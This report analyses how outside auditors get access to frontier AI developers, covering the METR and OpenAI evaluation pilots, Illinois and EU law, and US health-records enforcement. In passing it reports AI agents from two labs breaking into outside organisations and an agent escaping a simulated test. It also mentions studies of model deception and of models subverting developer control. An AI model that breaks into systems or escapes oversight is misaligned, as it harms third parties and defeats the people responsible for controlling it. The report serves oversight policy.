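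Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was receiving employee-like access. Press coverage concentrated on METR's right to publish. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) said that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

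METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for reaching them. METR had secured the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

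METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's confidence in a figure of about two rested partly on material that the public cannot see, so another auditor can't repeat the analysis. METR says readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR recorded this explanation without endorsing it. The explanation is credible, and it isn't purely commercial, because if faster AI development is dangerous, the public also has an interest in keeping such information private. But Anthropic both benefited from the secrecy and decided how much was necessary. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A regulator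 entitled to read the full version could have judged each redaction without making the contents public.

### OpenAI's narrower version

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as four outside organisations that would work inside the company. Two of them published detailed terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month, six-person study of whether models try to subvert their developers' control. The table compares these terms with those of the two completed projects.

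| Auditor and host | Time | Main access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | 6 days | About 1,300 transcripts, message-board data, nine researchers; no querying of the main model | OpenAI may redact non-public information; thirty verbatim passages of raw reasoning |
| METR at Anthropic | Over 11 weeks | Internal data, private risk report, about fifteen interviews | Anthropic may redact non-public information |
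| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 4 months | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, researchers | OpenAI may request redaction of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable; special rule for what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts, safety documents | OpenAI may request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

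Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Critics said the same about the programme as a whole in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack. She said conversations with employees matter because they show outsiders what they have missed.

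If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo's rules require the team to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. This would probably make an employee with a complaint about her managers hesitate. Apollo also can't publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction protects OpenAI from casual or mistaken remarks, but it could also keep an accurate warning out of the report if the only evidence is one engineer's word. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

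OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to employees the company has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The first point is fair. Without standards, people outside OpenAI can compare the terms only with what Altman promised, and the terms fall short of that.

A more troubling restriction is that Transluce cannot publish any results about internal-only models, though its staff will be able to study at least one. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was also internal-only. Under the same terms, an assessor who noticed the warning signs beforehand could have told OpenAI but not the public. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions there. Someone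 besides the company's executives will therefore have a complete copy, although the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. If it does, outsiders will be able to see refusals that would normally stay private. It would be useful for other auditors to do the same, and a law could require it with little risk to trade secrets.

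The other two arrangements differ widely. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards) and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. This freedom suits an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers to help them improve safety. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may be valuable, but the term "independent assessment" fits it only loosely.

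Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a real step by a company that nobody was forcing to act, but insists that it does not keep Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the promise of 12 September. OpenAI could do this because nobody enforces a pledge. A company, whether OpenAI or Anthropic, can replace its pledge with a smaller one two months later and face nothing worse than criticism.

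As of early December, Anthropic's pledge has produced much more evidence than OpenAI's. METR has published its findings on Anthropic. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. At OpenAI, Transluce's six weeks were due to begin only this month, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment early next year, after the pilot, but have not settled its terms.

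## What access AI laws and bills already require

OpenAI could narrow its September pledge because no law held the company to it. By then, legislators in Illinois and the European Union had written some rights of access into law. Illinois gives an auditor hired by the developer a right to see "materials". The EU lets the European Commission, and experts it appoints, examine the model itself. Most other American laws in this area regulate who may audit or what a developer must publish, but don't require anyone to give access to a model.

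### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became Public Act 104-0538 in July 2026, requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify. These are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year.

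Section 10(d) defines a compliance audit, in which the auditor checks whether the company has followed section 10. That section requires the company to write, publish and follow a safety framework, issue a report with each new model, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, but doesn't have to judge whether the framework is strict enough.

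For this work she "shall be granted access to all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of anything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may impose security protocols to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can make her read on its premises, limit her notes and copying, stop her from taking anything away, and bind her to confidentiality. The Act sets no test for when a restriction goes too far. A complete ban on notes, for example, could force her to write up hundreds of documents from memory.

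The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent bribery better than they prevent commercial pressure, because a developer that dislikes a strict report can hire another auditor the following year.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit. "Confidential business information" is a ground for restricting the auditor but not for redacting the report, so a developer has no obvious basis for redacting a fact that is embarrassing but not secret.

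Illinois's Attorney General and Emergency Management Agency receive only the redacted copy of the audit report, and the same redactions apply if they request the report. The drafters evidently expected officials to hold some unredacted reports, because a separate clause exempts any in the state's possession from public-records requests. But section 10(d) gives officials no way to demand one. It is therefore unclear whether any Illinois regulator could check redactions like those Anthropic made to METR's work.

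### Whether "materials" includes the model

The Act doesn't define "materials", so an auditor who wanted to query a model or study its activations would have to argue that the model counts as one.

Much of the wording seems to be about access to documents. The access clause's only example is unredacted versions of published materials, and the security protocols cover note taking, copying and removal. The Act defines "model weight" but doesn't use the term in the access clause. Elsewhere, it requires developers to disclose the involvement of "third-party evaluators" when they release a model, which suggests that the Illinois General Assembly saw testing a model and auditing compliance as different jobs.

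However, the clause covers "all" materials that are reasonably necessary, and its list of examples is open-ended. Section 10 requires the developer to implement its framework as well as publish it. If the framework promises that a filter blocks requests for help with biological weapons, an auditor can hardly confirm this from a memo, so she could reasonably insist on sending the model such requests, or at least on seeing raw test results.

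An auditor's access would depend on how specific the developer's own framework is. If the developer promises a measurable level of protection, the auditor has grounds to measure it. A developer has a reason to promise less, because if it promises only to "assess and mitigate" risks, it can respond to the auditor with minutes of meetings. A future amendment could fix this by listing the model, its safeguards and its test results in the access clause.

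As the Act stands, the auditor has a strong claim to documents, an arguable claim to query the model, and a weak claim to its weights or activations. Of the four access levels, this is mostly outside-the-box access. It is still valuable because an outsider with an ordinary account can't see internal test results and logs.

### Refusals in Illinois

The violations that carry a civil penalty under Section 25 include failing to have the audit done, failing to publish a required document, making false statements and failing to follow the company's own framework. Withholding materials from the auditor is not listed.

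The Attorney General could argue that an audit done without the necessary materials isn't the audit that section 10(d) requires. That seems the better reading, because otherwise there would be no penalty for refusing access. A developer would reply that it hired an auditor and published her report, and that legislators would have listed refusals as violations if they had wanted to penalise them. A developer that lied to the auditor about its framework would be in a worse position, since the ban on false statements doesn't appear to be limited to public ones.

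The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. Only the Attorney General can sue under the Act, so an auditor who is refused access can't do so herself. The Act also provides no arbitrator and sets no deadline for answering her requests.

An auditor who is refused information has some leverage. Her report must describe her methods and the nature of the information she reviewed, so she can record in it what she requested and did not receive. Embarrassment isn't a lawful ground for redacting that passage. The Act also protects employees who work on serious safety incidents if they report violations to the Attorney General, and one of them might report a refusal that the auditor was too cautious to mention.

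### The European Union: access for the Commission and its experts

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission an inspection power, which its AI Office uses day to day. Private auditors get access under this power only if the Commission appoints them.

The European Commission normally starts by requesting documents. In its official text of the EU AI Act, *Article 91* lets it request the documentation that providers of general-purpose models must keep, plus anything else it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information wanted and set a deadline. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are the large-scale dangers of the most capable models, without a failed information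 request first. In both cases, the Commission can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

That phrase left room for argument about how deep the access goes. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) removes most of that ambiguity. The European Commission adopted it on 20 July, and it took effect on 10 August. Under the regulation, a decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including a time limit. The decision may also set minimum speeds and capacity, which would stop a provider from offering a connection too slow to run thousands of queries.

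The access can include model weights, source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can match or exceed the access that the provider's own employees have. Altman promised this "employee-like access", but OpenAI's programme did not provide it. The access requested must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, so a fairness test wouldn't automatically justify a demand for weights.

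Another clause requires providers to ensure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes an appropriate evaluation. This is very close to a duty not to block access, but it protects only the Commission and its experts. The Commission can also make a provider stop logging the Commission's activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Without this power, a provider could read the evaluators' queries and adjust the model to pass.

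The Commission chooses the experts through a call for applications, a standing list, its scientific panel or a procurement procedure. It must consider an expert's shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with the provider or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce have all made agreements with developers in 2026. These agreements don't automatically exclude them, but the groups with the most experience of working inside developers will have the most ties to explain. A provider can object to an expert if it gives reasons, but it can't veto the choice.

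Experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the regulation gives them no right to publish their findings, so the regulator could receive a full evaluation that the public never sees.

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to give access. For a company with $100 billion in turnover, the maximum would be $3 billion, a thousand times the highest single penalty in Illinois. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, which could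 matter more than a fine to a company about to launch one.

### First use of the EU powers

Before August, the Commission depended on companies to give it access voluntarily. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access while officials were still pressing Anthropic for access to its Claude Mythos model. A Commission spokesperson said that once the new powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

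The powers began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. The requests covered topics including security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also mentions copyright.

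The European Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into outside organisations, in the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). In November it asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

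All the reported steps are requests for information, not evaluations of a model. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, organisations urge EU leaders to go further because the most demanding obligations still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the AI Office to evaluate models and, if necessary, impose fines and remove models from the market.

Limited staff may be one obstacle. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), roughly one for each company that received a request. METR spent most of its eleven weeks at Anthropic on a single question. Appointed experts could help, but the Commission would have to choose and supervise them.

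A potentially more serious obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think this puts testing out of the Commission's reach. The Commission maintains in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that providers' duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but an agent that escapes from a simulated test doesn't clearly fit that description.

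If the exemption covers research prototypes, the Commission could demand access to the models that customers use but not to the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident. A court will probably have to decide whether it does. Until then, the usefulness of the regulation's broad list of access rights depends on how the Commission interprets the Act.

### What the code of practice adds

The EU AI Act has no provisions on auditors whom the Commission has not appointed. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

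Signatories commit to having independent external evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models with systemic risk. They can skip the external testing if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. They also commit to giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable versions of the model, to versions with the fewest safeguards, and to the reasoning the model writes before it answers.

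The code also restricts developers' conduct in ways that the Illinois Act doesn't. Signatories promise not to store or analyse evaluators' test queries without permission. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules on safety, privacy and disclosure, and ordinarily not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms would have helped some of the uninvited researchers whom platforms threatened or cut off, but only if the company had first accepted them as evaluators under criteria it sets itself.

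The code has no penalties of its own, but the Commission can consider a company's commitments under it when setting a fine, and a signatory that ignored them would find it harder to show that it had met its legal duties. The AI Office is still working out what good external evaluation requires. It has published a European Commission report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on evaluators' qualifications and independence. It has also planned a workshop on embedded evaluators for January 2027. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks what these evaluators should be able to see, when a provider may redact their findings, and how to resolve disputes about scope. These questions are detailed enough to suggest that the AI Office knows where voluntary arrangements have gone wrong.

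### The three texts compared

The table compares the Illinois Act, the EU's inspection power and the code on the seven elements of a duty not to block access.

| Element | Illinois Act | EU Articles 91 and 92, with Regulation 2026/1755 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models | Signatories, for models with systemic risk |
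| Information | Materials reasonably necessary for a compliance audit | Documents and the model, up to or beyond employee-level access | Most capable versions, versions with the fewest safeguards, written reasoning |
| Who may ask | The auditor the developer hires | The Commission and experts it appoints | Evaluators the developer appoints or accepts |
| Forbidden conduct | Withholding necessary materials, by implication | Delay; constraints that materially impede evaluation | Retaliation, storing test queries without permission, long publication delays |
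| Exceptions | No ground for refusal; security protocols and redactions | No listed ground for refusal; access must suit the purpose, and deadlines can move | Similarly safe models; no qualified evaluator found |
| Enforcer | Attorney General only | Commission, with court review of fines | AI Office, through the AI Act |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; refusal not listed | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own |

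The EU's inspection power is the strongest on paper in almost every row, but it serves the regulator. Illinois requires an outside audit every year, whereas the Commission can choose never to open an evaluation. The EU's wording on access would help Illinois auditors a great deal, and the European public would benefit if the EU adopted Illinois's duty to publish a report.

Comparing the texts of these laws and bills can't establish how much access auditors will get. Nobody can test what "reasonably necessary" covers in Illinois before 2028. The wording also doesn't show whether developers will comply promptly, hand over large numbers of useless documents, or litigate until the model is obsolete. Even a long period without reported refusals would be ambiguous, because developers might be cooperating or auditors might have stopped asking for things they expected not to get.

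### Other American laws and bills

Legislators elsewhere in the US have concentrated on transparency and on creating independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) surveys most of these measures as they stood in October 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are earlier transparency laws.

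| Measure | Status | Main provision on outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers disclose how they use outside evaluators; no duty to have an audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, effective January 2027 | Published safety framework and incident reports; no duty to have an audit |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | State designates IVOs; no company has to use one |
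| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | Voluntary pilot with up to five IVOs |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Very large developers undergo assessment by a licensed IVO every six months |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Twice-yearly audits by IVOs licensed by CAISI |
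| Anthropic's draft bill | Proposal to Congress, October 2026 | Government acts if an evaluation finds imminent catastrophic risk |

California now has rules for who can be an IVO and a registry for auditors, but no law requires developers to give IVOs or registered auditors access to their models or data. An earlier draft of SB 53 required a yearly audit, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. A designated IVO in California will therefore negotiate access with the developer, much as METR does today. The state's approval might give it a little more bargaining power, since a company that wants a credible audit will prefer an approved auditor.

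Connecticut instead gives companies a reason to cooperate. A company whose system passes verification can use that as supporting evidence if it is sued. An IVO can withhold its approval if the company won't show it enough, but a company with something serious to hide can stay out of the pilot.

The two federal texts would make audits compulsory and more frequent than in Illinois. The Great American AI Act draft would also give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, which would protect an auditor whose findings cost a developer money. Anthropic's proposal sets a much higher bar for government action. Kalkar and colleagues describe it as limited to imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An evaluator would need extensive access to show that such a risk was imminent.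 If the developer refused that access and the evaluator couldn't tell, the trigger as described would not be met, and the government could not act under the proposal.

Federal law could also preempt, or override, the state laws. The draft Great American AI Act would preempt some state rules on AI. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them, and Congress has not passed a general ban on such laws. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER AI Act before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Their win probably makes broad preemption without federal rules to replace the state laws less likely.

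Illinois's emergency agency can designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state Act, but only if those rules include independent audit requirements at least substantially equivalent to the Act's. A developer that opts for the federal rules and then breaks them also violates the Illinois Act. The text leaves open whether a federal audit with a narrower right of access would count as "substantially equivalent."

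### Settling disputes over access

Neither Illinois nor the EU provides a quick, neutral way to settle a disagreement between an auditor and a developer. Illinois law assigns nobody to resolve such disputes. In the EU, the Commission decides what access it needs, and the provider can contest a fine afterwards. Kalkar and colleagues, most of whom work for organisations that carry out or promote AI evaluation, propose a procedure that would suit auditors who aren't regulators.

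1. Before testing, the IVO writes a plan. It states the question, the version of the system, the intended use, the people affected, the methods and the evidence needed, along with where, how and for how long the IVO will have access.
2. A separate oversight body decides whether the requested access is proportionate to the question and the risk. It also checks the IVO's security.
3. If the IVO later needs more, it records the request, the reason and the effect on the assessment.
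4. A company that objects must propose an alternative, as platforms can when researchers request data under the EU's Digital Services Act.
5. If the two sides can't agree, an independent arbitration authority decides whether the company must comply or whether its alternative is good enough. The decision is final and binding.
6. If evidence is still missing, the report distinguishes what passed, what failed and what the IVO could not assess. "Insufficient evidence" is a valid finding.

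The plan would limit speculative requests and give the arbitrator something definite to rule on. It fits less well with experimental evidence that auditors often don't know at the start which fault they are looking for. The third step helps, as long as the oversight body accepts a new suspicion as a good reason and answers quickly. A month-long dispute could outlast the evaluation, so the arbitrator would need to rule within days.

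Kalkar and colleagues also want the law to bind companies beyond the one under audit. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside vendor, FAST Enterprises, to answer data requests about its automated system. When the state's Auditor General asked for data, the agency failed to provide it credibly, completely and on time, which impeded later audits. Even a public official auditing a public agency could not get the necessary information, because a contractor held it. The Illinois Act has a similar gap, since it places no duty on a cloud host or other supplier that holds a developer's logs.

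If an auditor can report that the evidence was insufficient, developers gain less by stalling, because they can't get a clean report by withholding evidence. Financial auditors can already decline to give an opinion, and explain why, when a client restricts their work severely enough. The Illinois Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", so AI auditors there could argue that they may do the same.

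How much this would worry a developer depends on what it loses without a favourable finding. In Connecticut, it would lose its supporting evidence in court. In Illinois, it could publish the inconclusive report and keep selling the model, because the Act does not make release depend on the audit's result.

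## Health records: the enforcement record of the information-blocking ban

Illinois auditors won't start work until 2028, so the access clause in the state's Act has no enforcement history. The US ban on information blocking has a long history by comparison, since Congress passed it in December 2016 and it has applied to hospitals and software companies since April 2021. By July 2026, people had filed more than 2,500 reports of possible violations, but as far as public records show, nobody has paid a penalty.

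### Why Congress banned information blocking

In 2009, Congress began paying hospitals and doctors to replace paper files with electronic records. Senator Tim Kaine said at a Senate hearing in March 2026 that 96% of hospitals had electronic records, according to AMCP's *Senate HELP Committee Holds Hearing on Improving Patient Outcomes Through Next-Generation Care* (2026). But the records often didn't move between hospitals.

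Many of the obstacles were commercial. Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026), a law firm's advisory, lists restrictive contracts, proprietary interfaces, excessive fees and strategic delays. A software vendor has an obvious reason to make it hard for a hospital to move its data to a competitor, and a hospital may likewise want to make it hard for patients to take their records to another hospital. Doctors who couldn't see earlier results ordered the same tests again.

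ONC, the health department's office for health technology, and OIG, its inspector general, share most of the responsibility for the ban. Their *Enforcement Alert* (2025) warns that blocking puts taxpayers' large investment in electronic records at risk. Legislators can't make that argument about most AI models, because private investors paid for them. To justify banning companies from blocking auditors, legislators would have to point to the risks to the public, as they do for nursing home inspections.

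### The definition and the three kinds of actor

The Cures Act bans practices likely to interfere with or "materially discourage" access to electronic health information, as OIG and ONC explain. The ban doesn't cover practices that another law requires or that fit one of ONC's exceptions. Because a practice only has to be likely to have these effects, the government doesn't need to prove that a particular patient went without her records. A high fee or a needlessly slow procedure can "materially discourage" access even if the holder never refuses anyone. Since October 2022, the ban has applied to essentially all the electronic information that providers use to make decisions about a patient.

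The Act regulates three kinds of actor, but it doesn't expect the same knowledge from each.

| Actor | What the government must show it knew | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of certified health software | It knew, or should have known, that the practice was likely to interfere | Fines of up to $1 million per violation; loss of certification |
| Health information exchanges and networks | It knew, or should have known, that the practice was likely to interfere | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
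| Health care providers | It knew that the practice was unreasonable and likely to interfere | Lower Medicare payments or exclusion from a Medicare programme |

If a vendor releases an update that stops patients' apps from retrieving their records, it may be liable even if it never tested the update, because it should have known what would happen. Providers get more protection. *10 ways your practice could be information blocking without knowing it* (Reynolds, 2026) describes medical practices that hold back laboratory results until a doctor signs off, or that send every records request to a fax machine. A practice has a defence if it sincerely thought its policy was reasonable, even if the policy kept patients from their records.

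McDermott's *HHS announces information blocking enforcement “crackdown”* notes that the $1 million cap is subject to inflation adjustments. How much a company might owe depends on how the inspector general counts violations. At a conference in March 2026, Thomas Keane, who heads ONC, praised the law for leaving this open and said that penalties could in theory be "quite large" (Healthcare Dive, 2026). But in an example that the inspector general published with its penalty rule, a company that makes one system change that automatically blocks every request from a particular platform commits a single violation (Compliance Today, 2026). The fine would depend partly on how many patients were affected and how long the blockage lasted, but the cap would still apply. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with a single policy of refusing all auditors might face one fine of at most $1 million.

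Providers face what the Act calls "disincentives" instead of fines. Hospitals can lose part of the yearly increase in their payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. Clinicians get a zero in one category of the score that helps set their Medicare pay. Groups in a programme that rewards saving Medicare money can lose their place for at least a year. ONC will also publish offenders' names, which may worry a hospital as much as the lost money.

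### Nine years from the Act to the first notices

The table gives the main steps, most of them from Alston & Bird.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2016 | Congress passes the Cures Act |
| April 2021 | ONC's rules begin to apply, and ONC starts counting complaints |
| September 2023 | The inspector general gains the power to fine developers and exchanges |
| July 2024 | The health department completes its disincentives for providers |
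| September 2025 | Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. orders a crackdown |
| February 2026 | ONC announces its first notices to software developers |
| October 2026 | ONC relaxes its certification rules but puts off decisions on information blocking |

HHS (2025), the health department, promised more resources and an "active enforcement" stance when it announced the crackdown. Healthcare Law Insights, a law firm's blog, reported no public enforcement action as of December 2025, though it called enforcement "imminent". According to Spencer Fane's *Information Blocking Enforcement on the Horizon* (2026), Keane confirmed in February 2026 that there had been none since the Act passed.

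He also announced that ONC had begun sending notices of potential nonconformity to some developers of certified software. These notices tell a company that it may be breaking the conditions of its certification. They carry no fine, but Healthcare Dive described them as the first potential enforcement action in nearly a decade.

The government seems to have imposed no penalties for information blocking as of early December 2026. The trade publication HIPAA Journal reported in spring 2026 that there had been none. The inspector general's page, updated on 27 May, explains how an investigation works but mentions no completed case. Reed Smith's *Information blocking rules update* (2026) found that no provider had been publicly penalised as of July, though investigations were reportedly under way. An investigation can remain confidential for months, so a case may be close to completion. Still,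 Alston & Bird's lawyers expected precedent-setting public actions in 2026, and the year is nearly over.

### Who complains

Complaints came in at a steady rate until the government promised to act on them. Healthcare IT News' *ONC receives nearly 300 info blocking reports* gave the first official count, 299 submissions, in early 2022. ONC's *Perspectives on Information Blocking* (2024) put the total at 923, and Healy and Weaver's *IB Claims and ONC Direct Review* (2025) put it at 1,420 by the end of August 2025, an average of about 27 a month. The rate hardly changed after fines became available in 2023 or after the provider disincentives of 2024.

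The rate of complaints rose sharply after the crackdown began. Holland & Knight (2026) counted nearly 1,600 complaints by February 2026, and ONC's *Information Blocking Claims* (2026) lists 1,888 submissions by the end of March, with about 67 a month arriving since August. Reed Smith's July total implies at least 150 a month after March. It seems likelier that people complained because they had heard about the crackdown and thought someone might now read their complaint than that blocking had become more common.

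ONC classed 1,792 of the submissions it had received by March as possible claims of information blocking. Patients submitted about 61% of them. Of these claims, 1,407 named providers, 293 named certified software developers and 19 named exchanges or networks. Most claims therefore concern providers, whom the government can't fine and whose knowledge is hardest to prove. ONC stresses that a logged claim has not necessarily been investigated.

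The organisations that deal with record holders every day rarely complain. In national surveys cited by Healy and Weaver, who work at ONC, 97% of hospitals and 92% of the organisations that run health information exchanges said they never or rarely report possible blocking to the health department. Healy and Weaver suggest that some of these organisations fear retaliation from the company they would report. The law keeps complainants' identities out of public-records releases, but a vendor with few customers in a region could often guess who had complained.

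AI auditors have more in common with the exchanges than with patients. A patient can report a hospital and never go back, but an auditor such as METR needs the same few developers to give it access again next year. METR has acknowledged that this affected how it drafted and redacted its report on OpenAI. An AI regulator that waited for complaints would probably receive few from the people best placed to make them. It could instead require every auditor to file a log of what it requested, what it received and how long it took. Developers would have little reason to treat the log as a hostile act if every auditor had to file one.

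### Why enforcement took so long

Much of the delay came from writing the rules one after another. Congress left ONC to work out the details of the ban, and ONC's rules didn't apply until April 2021. HHS-OIG, the inspector general's office, based its penalty rule on ONC's rules. The penalty rule took effect in September 2023 and doesn't apply to earlier conduct, so for 29 months a developer could break the ban without risking a fine. Enforcement against providers had to wait for another rule, which the department completed more than seven years after the Act.

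Every penalty was available after July 2024, so rulemaking can't explain the enforcement record since then. Divided authority may be part of the explanation. ONC writes the rules, collects the complaints and oversees certification. The inspector general investigates and fines developers and exchanges. If the inspector general finds that a provider has blocked information, it has to refer the case to the department, where the agency that runs Medicare applies the disincentive.

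At the March hearing, Senator Roger Marshall asked Keane whether any of the cases ONC had referred to the inspector general had gone forward. Keane replied that he was barred from knowing the details of the inspector general's investigations. There are good reasons to keep investigations independent, but the official responsible for the ban could not tell Congress whether anyone was close to being penalized for breaking it. If ONC doesn't know why cases stall, it can't easily learn which of its definitions are hard to enforce.

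Violations are also hard to prove. Investigators have to check the facts of each case against every element of the definition, including what the actor knew. A company that fails to meet an exception hasn't automatically broken the law, because the inspector general considers all the circumstances. For a provider, investigators also need evidence that somebody knew the practice was unreasonable. They might find it in an email from a manager who wanted to stop patients from leaving, but they are less likely to find it when a clinic has never reconsidered an old habit.

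The inspector general's priorities suggest that the office may look for more than the law requires. It favours cases where the conduct harmed patients, seriously impaired care, lasted a long time or cost the government or others money. It also gives priority to cases where the actor had actual knowledge, although a developer can be liable for what it should have known. These priorities make sense for an office that can't pursue everything, and they probably lead to stronger cases, but they make a developer that avoids asking how its software affects data sharing a lower priority than one that blocks access deliberately.

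A shortage of investigators is plausible but harder to document. The inspector general also polices fraud and other misconduct in the department's programmes, and it selects which complaints to pursue. The crackdown's main promise was extra resources, which implies there had been too few. No official announcement gives the number of people working on information blocking.

ONC also prefers persuasion. Keane told senators that his office assumes everyone in the market wants to be a good actor. When it finds blocking, it explains what the company should have done, then sends a notice and refers the case to the inspector general if the conduct continues. AMCP, a managed-care pharmacy association, observed that he described software vendors and insurers as willing partners, whereas recent witnesses at other hearings on health costs had not. Persuasion may get records moving sooner than a contested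 fine would, but it creates no precedent from which other companies could learn the limits.

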